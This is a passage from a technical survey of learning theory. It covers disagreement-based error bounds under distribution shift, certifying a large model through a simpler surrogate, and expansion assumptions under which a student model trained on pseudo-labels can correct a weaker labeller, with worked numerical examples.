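Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to $h$'s label. They present it as consistent for any number of labels. At $a$, the total loss is now smallest at $p=0.9/1.9$, or about 47 per cent. Because this is below one half, the critic disagrees with $h$ according to their analysis.

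That conclusion is correct for two labels but not for ten. The new loss does not depend on how the critic divides the other 53 per cent. If the critic divides it equally, each other label gets about 6 per cent, so $h$'s label is still the most likely and the critic agrees with $h$. This critic minimises the new loss exactly but has a discrepancy of 0. By the paper's definition, the new loss is therefore also inconsistent when there are more than two labels. One repair would be to ignore $h$'s label whenever $p$ is below one half and output the most likely of the others.

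The new loss still works better in practice. Apart from sampling error, any critic's measured discrepancy is a lower bound on the maximum, so a loss that yields larger values gets closer to that maximum. The new loss matched or beat Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, however, the error bound failed more often than $\delta$ allows when $\delta$ was small. Some of the tested models used domain-adversarial training, which may explain some of the excess failures.

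Marchant and colleagues also let an adversary perturb up to half of the target inputs to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. Of the three losses compared, theirs found the largest discrepancy in 87.5 per cent of cases without an attack and in every case with half of the inputs attacked. They acknowledge that these experiments also show that the bound's assumptions can fail. A better search helps only if some critic in the class has a discrepancy with $h$ at least as large as the true rule's.

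The loss also improved a test for harmful shifts, which raises an alarm when a critic can disagree with a deployed model unusually often on new data. On heart-disease records with five severity levels and ten new patients, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.821 to 0.908. This area is the probability that a shifted sample gets a higher alarm score than an unshifted one. With 50 patients, the test was nearly perfect with either loss.

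### Certifying a large model through a simpler one

If there is no shift, a bound doesn't need an assumption about the worst critic. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, consider a large model $f$ with no useful generalisation bound of its own and a simpler surrogate model $h$ that has one. On $m$ fresh unlabelled inputs from the same distribution, the two models give different labels $k$ times. For two models fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

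$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\le R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)+\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta).$$

The last term is the largest disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer mismatches in $m$ inputs would have a probability of at least $\delta$. If two models agree on all of 10,000 inputs and $\delta=0.01$, this term is 0.05 per cent, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.5 per cent. The bound combines this term with the triangle inequality for risk and disagreement, which the bank used earlier to compare its fraud detectors.

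The first use is to certify $f$ by adding a known bound on the surrogate's risk. Bazinet and colleagues did this for a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, with test errors of 0.50 and 5.84 per cent. They tried several kinds of surrogate:

| Source of the bound | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Network determined by a few selected examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90 | 57.13 |
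| Network with a short description (model compression) | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Random network with a PAC-Bayesian bound | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Earlier bound that partitions the input space, no surrogate | 86.55 | 90.58 |

Random guessing among ten equally common labels has an error of 90 per cent, so the earlier bound is nearly useless. Another earlier bound, based on the sizes of the network's weights, was vacuous by many orders of magnitude.

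The disagreement bounds are informative, but the bound on $f$ can never be smaller than the bound on $h$, even if $f$ is much more accurate. This is because every input that $f$ gets right and $h$ gets wrong counts as a disagreement. With model compression on CIFAR-10, the surrogate has a test error of 14.95 per cent and a bound of 20.15 per cent. The large network's test error is less than half of the surrogate's, yet its bound is 35.06 per cent.

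Labelling the held-out inputs would also give a much tighter bound. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If the large network's error on those images were the same as its test error, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its risk at about 7.4 per cent, less than half the best figure in the table. The method is therefore useful mainly when fresh inputs are available but labelling them is too expensive.

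The second use is to train the surrogate to imitate $f$ on the unlabelled inputs, with $f$'s predictions as pseudo-labels. The surrogate now depends on the data used to measure disagreement, so the guarantee must hold for all possible surrogates at once, and the surrogate's complexity enters the bound twice. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They measured risk with a smooth loss of at most 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT2, while the test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. The GPT2 bound guarantees little because it is close to the maximum loss.

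The third use is to bound how much accuracy can change when one model replaces another, and it requires no known error bound for either. Bazinet and colleagues stored the weights of the same two language models with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up predictions. For the best 4-bit version of each, the bound on disagreement with the original was about 2 per cent. With 99 per cent confidence, the smaller version's error rate is therefore at most about two percentage points higher than the original's on the same kind of data.

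## When does stability under perturbation imply accuracy?

Low instability implies low standard risk if the inputs of each class are well connected, few inputs can be perturbed into another class, and a mostly correct labeller shows which class is which. Earlier bounds limited adversarial risk by adding instability to standard risk. The results here use instability to bound standard risk, and help explain why a classifier trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than its labeller.

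Stability alone doesn't imply accuracy, since a constant classifier is perfectly stable however inaccurate it is. Stability is also uninformative when the inputs are so far apart that their perturbation sets never overlap, because even random labels can then be perfectly stable. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. The features can match perfectly within every pair even if each image's features are chosen at random, so matching alone doesn't guarantee that the features will work well for classification.

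### Expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, exclude isolated inputs by assuming expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if their perturbation sets overlap, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ contains all neighbours of the inputs in a set $V$. If $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in class $i$, the class expands by a factor $c>1$ for sets up to size $a$ when

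$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),1\}\quad\text{for every }V\text{ with }P_i(V)\le a.$$

In words, every small set of inputs has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as probable as the set itself. The perturbation sets may include data augmentations, such as crops of a photograph, and these make the neighbourhoods larger.

Suppose one class is uniform on $[0,1]$, every true label is "positive", and a perturbation can move an input by up to 0.05, so inputs within 0.1 of each other are neighbours. A labeller mislabels 20 per cent of the inputs, and a second classifier, the student, trains on its outputs. A perfectly stable student must give the whole interval one label, because a chain of neighbours connects any two inputs. Labelling everything "positive" disagrees with the labeller on 20 per cent of inputs, and labelling everything "negative" disagrees on 80 per cent. So if a perfectly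 stable student disagrees with the labeller on less than 80 per cent of inputs, it must label every input "positive", which corrects all the labeller's errors.

Real students are not perfectly stable, so the location of the labeller's errors matters. If the errors fill ten short intervals spread evenly along the line, a student that copies the labeller is unstable everywhere. If they fill the single block $[0,0.2]$, the same student is unstable only between 0.15 and 0.25, which is 10 per cent of inputs. Training that gives disagreement and instability equal weight would then copy the block rather than correct it, because copying gives a loss of 0.1 and correcting gives 0.2. The neighbourhood of the scattered errors is five times as large as the errors, but the neighbourhood of the block is only 1.5 times as large. Expansion is determined by the worst case, so $c=1.5$ for sets of up to 20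 per cent.

High-dimensional data can expand much faster. Wei and colleagues consider Gaussian classes with variance $1/d$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Half-spaces have the smallest neighbourhoods among sets of a given probability, so a set containing half of the class grows to at least 84 per cent if neighbours can be one standard deviation apart. If they can be three standard deviations apart, a set containing 16 per cent grows to at least about 98 per cent, a factor of 6. With 10,000 coordinates, one standard deviation is only 0.01, while a typical input lies about 1 from the centre of its class.

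### How a student corrects its labeller

Let $g$ be the labeller, $h$ the student and $\varepsilon=R_{\mathcal{D}}(g)$ the labeller's standard risk. Wei and colleagues assume that $g$ errs on less than a third of each class and that every set no larger than its error rate in the worst class expands by more than a factor of 3. Every student then satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\le\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,g)+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})-\varepsilon,$$

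where $c$ is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the labeller's worst error rate in any class.

The proof is short when the student is perfectly stable. Let $V$ be the set of inputs that both classifiers get wrong, and let $v$ be its probability.

1. The student gives neighbours the same label, so it also errs on every neighbour of $V$ in the same class. These neighbours have a total probability of at least $cv$.
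2. The labeller errs on only $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, so it is right on at least $cv-\varepsilon$ of these neighbours. The student disagrees with it there.
3. The student also disagrees with the labeller on the $\varepsilon-v$ of errors that it corrects. The total disagreement $d$ is therefore at least $(c-1)v$, which gives $v\le d/(c-1)$.
4. The student's new errors, on inputs that the labeller got right, have a probability of at most $d-(\varepsilon-v)$. Adding $v$ gives a total risk of at most $d-\varepsilon+2v$, and step 3 turns this into the bound.

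For an imperfectly stable student, the proof must allow for inputs at which step 1 fails, which adds the instability term.

Suppose the labeller errs on 20 per cent of each class, $c=5$, and the student disagrees with the labeller on 20 per cent of inputs and is unstable on 1 per cent. The bound on the student's error is then $0.30+0.025-0.20$, or 12.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from the triangle inequality. Setting $h=g$ shows that the labeller itself must be unstable on at least 16 per cent of inputs, so a student that matched it exactly, errors included, would be just as unstable.

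Training that minimises the right-hand side of the bound gives a student with a risk of at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\varepsilon+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the instability of the true labelling rule. The first term is below $\varepsilon$ only if $c>3$. A poor labeller also limits $c$, however well the data expand. If its errors are equally common in each class and $\mu=0$, the best possible guarantee is $2\varepsilon^2/(1-\varepsilon)$. This is 2.2 per cent for a labeller with a risk of 10 per cent, 10 per cent for one with 20, and about 26 per cent for one with 30.

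Expansion of larger sets removes the labeller's risk from the bound. Assume that sets of up to half of each class expand by $c$, and that the student is right on at least half of each class. Any neighbour of a stable mistake in the same class is either another stable mistake or unstable. The stable mistakes therefore have a probability of at most $I_{\mathcal{U}}/(c-1)$, unless their neighbourhood fills the class. Adding the unstable inputs gives

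$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\le\max\Big\{\frac{c}{c-1},2\Big\}\,I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}).$$

With $c=1.5$ and an instability of 1 per cent, the risk is at most 3 per cent. The labeller is needed only to ensure that the student is right on at least half of each class. For example, the labeller can be wrong on 20 per cent of a class if the student disagrees with it on at most 30 per cent of that class.

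Wei and colleagues prove a similar result without labels. They minimise instability but require the classifier to predict every class often enough, which excludes constant classifiers. The classifier then recovers the classes, but not which label belongs to each.

All these bounds depend on instability over the whole distribution, so training on a sample again requires uniform convergence. Wei and colleagues address this with a margin that measures how much change a network can tolerate in all its layers at once. The sampling term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size, but grows with the size of the weights.

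### When the labeller knows only the source

In domain adaptation, a labeller trained on the source may be wrong on most of the target. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao et al., 2021) therefore requires only that the labeller be informative on the source. The paper divides the source into subpopulations $S_i$ and the target into matching subpopulations $T_i$. All inputs in $S_i$ and $T_i$ share one true label. For example, $S_i$ might contain poodles and $T_i$ Labradors, all labelled "dog". On each $S_i$, the labeller must give the correct label more often than any other, by a margin of at least $\gamma$.

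Their method considers only classifiers with an instability of at most $\mu$ on an equal mixture of the two domains, and chooses the one that disagrees least with the labeller on the source. If each pair $S_i\cup T_i$ expands by $c$ for sets up to half its size, then

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)\le\max\Big\{\frac{c+1}{c-1},3\Big\}\,\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\mu$ also limits the instability of the true rule, and $r$ is the largest ratio of the target's share in $T_i$ to the source's share in $S_i$. This bound does not require the target risk as an input, unlike the link Deng and colleagues found between adversarial source risk and standard target risk.

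Suppose motorcycles make up half of the source vehicles and 90 per cent of the target vehicles, and vehicles are equally common in both domains. Then $r=1.8$. If there are two labels and the labeller is right on 80 per cent of every source subpopulation, $\gamma=0.6$. With $c=1.5$, the bound is $120\mu$, so $\mu=0.1$ per cent guarantees only that the target risk is at most 12 per cent. The labeller's errors do not add a separate term, but the bound is very sensitive to $\mu$.

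$S_i$ and $T_i$ must be connected but don't have to overlap. If they are disjoint, $S_i$ makes up half of their mixture, so expansion requires at least a fraction $c-1$ of $T_i$ to be neighbours of $S_i$ (half for $c=1.5$, all for $c\ge2$). Different pairs must not overlap, and pairs with different labels must rarely be within reach of each other, because otherwise $\mu$ is large.

Here, assuming that $\mu$ is small replaces the assumption that the ideal joint error is small. In the threshold example from domain adaptation, the source labels and unlabelled target inputs could not determine whether inputs above 1 were positive or negative. If perturbations can move inputs by 0.1, the true rule is unstable on 10 per cent of the mixture if those inputs are positive and 25 per cent if they are negative, because the label then also changes at 1. Assuming a small $\mu$ therefore favours the positive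 label, but the available data still cannot confirm it.

Cai and colleagues also tested FixMatch, an existing method that trains for consistent predictions, on a task with shifted subpopulations. It outperformed distribution-matching methods by over 8 per cent. This result supports the training method more than the bound, which is informative only when $\mu$ is very small.

### Strong students and weak labellers

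A labeller may also abstain. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study strong "student" models trained on the outputs of weaker ones. In their example, the labeller marks a film review "positive" if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", "negative" if the reverse is true, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing about the unlabelled reviews. A student built on a pretrained language model cannot easily reproduce the rule exactly, because reviews with similar meanings have similar features. Lang and colleagues show that Wei and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly if the labeller covers less than two thirds of the inputs.

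They give separate bounds for covered inputs, which have pseudo-labels, and uncovered ones. For a single class, let $\alpha$ be the labeller's error rate on covered inputs and $d$ the student's disagreement with it there. Let $I_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $I_{\mathrm{unc}}$ be the shares of covered and uncovered inputs at which the student is unstable. Under their conditions, the student's risks are at most

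$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\mathrm{cov}}&\le d+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{3c}{2}\Big)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,I_{\mathrm{cov}},\\
R_{\mathrm{unc}}&\le\max\Big\{q,\frac{d-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\Big\}+\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Big)I_{\mathrm{unc}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Expansion now relates two groups of inputs. In the first bound, if the student is right and stable on a share $u$ of the correctly labelled inputs, with $u$ above a minimum $q$, the neighbours of those inputs must include more than a share $cu$ of the mislabelled ones. The second bound requires sets of uncovered inputs to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled inputs.

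With $\alpha=d=0.2$, $c=0.75$, a small $q$ and an instability of 1 per cent, the bounds are about 18 per cent for covered inputs and 12 per cent for uncovered ones. The bound for uncovered inputs is lower, even though the student never trained on them, because it assumes a more regular pattern of neighbours.

Lang and colleagues also replace worst-case stability with an average. The student counts as stable at an input even if it labels a small share $\eta$ of the input's neighbours differently. If an input and a random neighbour get different labels 1 per cent of the time, at most 10 per cent of inputs can fail this test for $\eta=0.1$. But neighbourhoods must then remain large after losing a share $\eta$ of their connections, weighted by probability. This change matters for ordinary networks. The one on RobustBench has a worst-case instability of at least 94.78 per cent, so worst-case bounds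 give no information about its accuracy.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, require expansion between narrower groups of inputs. Some inputs contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard one, which only the strong model can learn. The weak model labels these inputs fairly accurately, so the strong model can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to inputs with only the hard pattern. Expansion only has to link the correctly labelled inputs with both patterns to the mislabelled inputs with only the hard one. In their experiments, weak-to-strong generalisation occurred where enough inputs had both patterns.

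*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) instead characterises the student's gain by its disagreement with the labeller. This is compatible with the bounds above, even though disagreement raises them, because a student can't correct the labeller's errors without disagreeing with it. In the interval example, the student that corrects every error gains 20 percentage points and has a disagreement of exactly 20 per cent.

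### Can expansion be checked on real data?

An ordinary sample can't be used to verify expansion, because its inputs are too far apart to be neighbours. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, two sampled inputs from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, while neighbours must be within 0.01. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the full range of images that a generative model, BigGAN, can produce. For misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours that were much closer than the nearest of 100,000 sampled images. This shows that some errors have correct neighbours, but it doesn't establish expansion, which is a claim about every small set.

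Lang and colleagues reduce the problem by checking only the sets that their student class can generate. They prove that a finite sample is then enough, provided that one can produce a neighbour of a given input on request. For film reviews they used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the set that expands least is still intractable, so they retrained the student on many samples and kept the smallest value. The table compares the resulting bounds, from tighter versions of the formulas above, with the worst error in five training runs:

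| Reviews | Labeller's error (%) | Bound on student's error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive, covered | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| Negative, uncovered | – | 37 | 16 |
| Positive, uncovered | – | 33 | 29 |

The bounds correctly separate the two covered classes, the one in which the student improves on its labeller and the one in which it doesn't, but two classes are encouraging but limited evidence. The search may have missed sets that expand less, which would make the bounds too low, although using one neighbour per input has the opposite effect. Measuring $\alpha$ and separating correct from incorrect pseudo-labels requires true labels, so the procedure tests the theory and does not replace a labelled test set.

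Later work has applied these bounds more often than it has tested the assumption behind them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) calculates a bound of 0.32 for covered inputs on images of cell nuclei, where the observed error was 0.17. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theory of Wei and colleagues to objectives that weight some errors more than others. *COSMOS* (2026), a method for training models across many separate devices, assumes expansion. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) notes that keeping only the labeller's most confident outputs lowers its error rate, but can also make covered inputs so unlike uncovered ones that the bound no longer applies.

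Research on the limits of robustness provides less favourable evidence. If every small set of images expanded quickly under tiny perturbations, an adversary could reach even a small error region from many inputs, so no imperfect classifier could be very robust. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) therefore searches image data for sets that expand as little as possible, by covering dense clusters of images and taking the region outside them. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the resulting limit allows much more robustness than the best adversarially trained networks achieve. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) reports a similar gap for generated images.

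The search suggests that some sets of real images hardly expand under small pixel changes. If a small set expands slowly overall, the part of it in at least one class must also expand slowly, so this is evidence against Wei and colleagues' assumption for such perturbations. Sets may still expand well when neighbourhoods include augmentations or paraphrases.

Average connectivity is easier to measure than worst-case connectivity. *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) estimates the average by training classifiers on pairs of classes and domains. Contrastive pre-training should transfer well if images of the same class in different domains are more closely connected than images that differ in both class and domain. The measured connectivities met this condition, and their ratios helped predict target accuracy. These averages do not rule out a poorly connected subset on which a student keeps its labeller's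 errors.

### When classes touch

If classes touch, even the true rule is unstable near the boundary, so $\mu$ cannot be small. In the first threshold example, $\mu$ is 10 per cent. With $c=5$, this alone would add 25 percentage points to the error bound of Wei and colleagues. Smaller perturbations reduce $\mu$ but also reduce expansion.

Two Gaussian classes with centres six standard deviations apart show the trade-off. The labeller errs on 10 per cent of each class, and the true rule assigns each input to the nearer centre. (The calculation ignores the 0.1 per cent of inputs that cross the midpoint.)

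| Largest perturbation (standard deviations) | Expansion factor | $\mu$ (%) | Guaranteed risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.00 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.50 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |

The guarantee is best at about 0.75 standard deviations. Beyond that, the growth in $\mu$ outweighs the gain from expansion, and at 1.5 the guarantee is worse than the labeller's risk of 10 per cent. Augmentations involve the same trade-off, since they help only if they connect inputs within a class much more often than inputs from different classes. Rotating handwritten digits by up to half a turn, for example, would connect sixes with nines.
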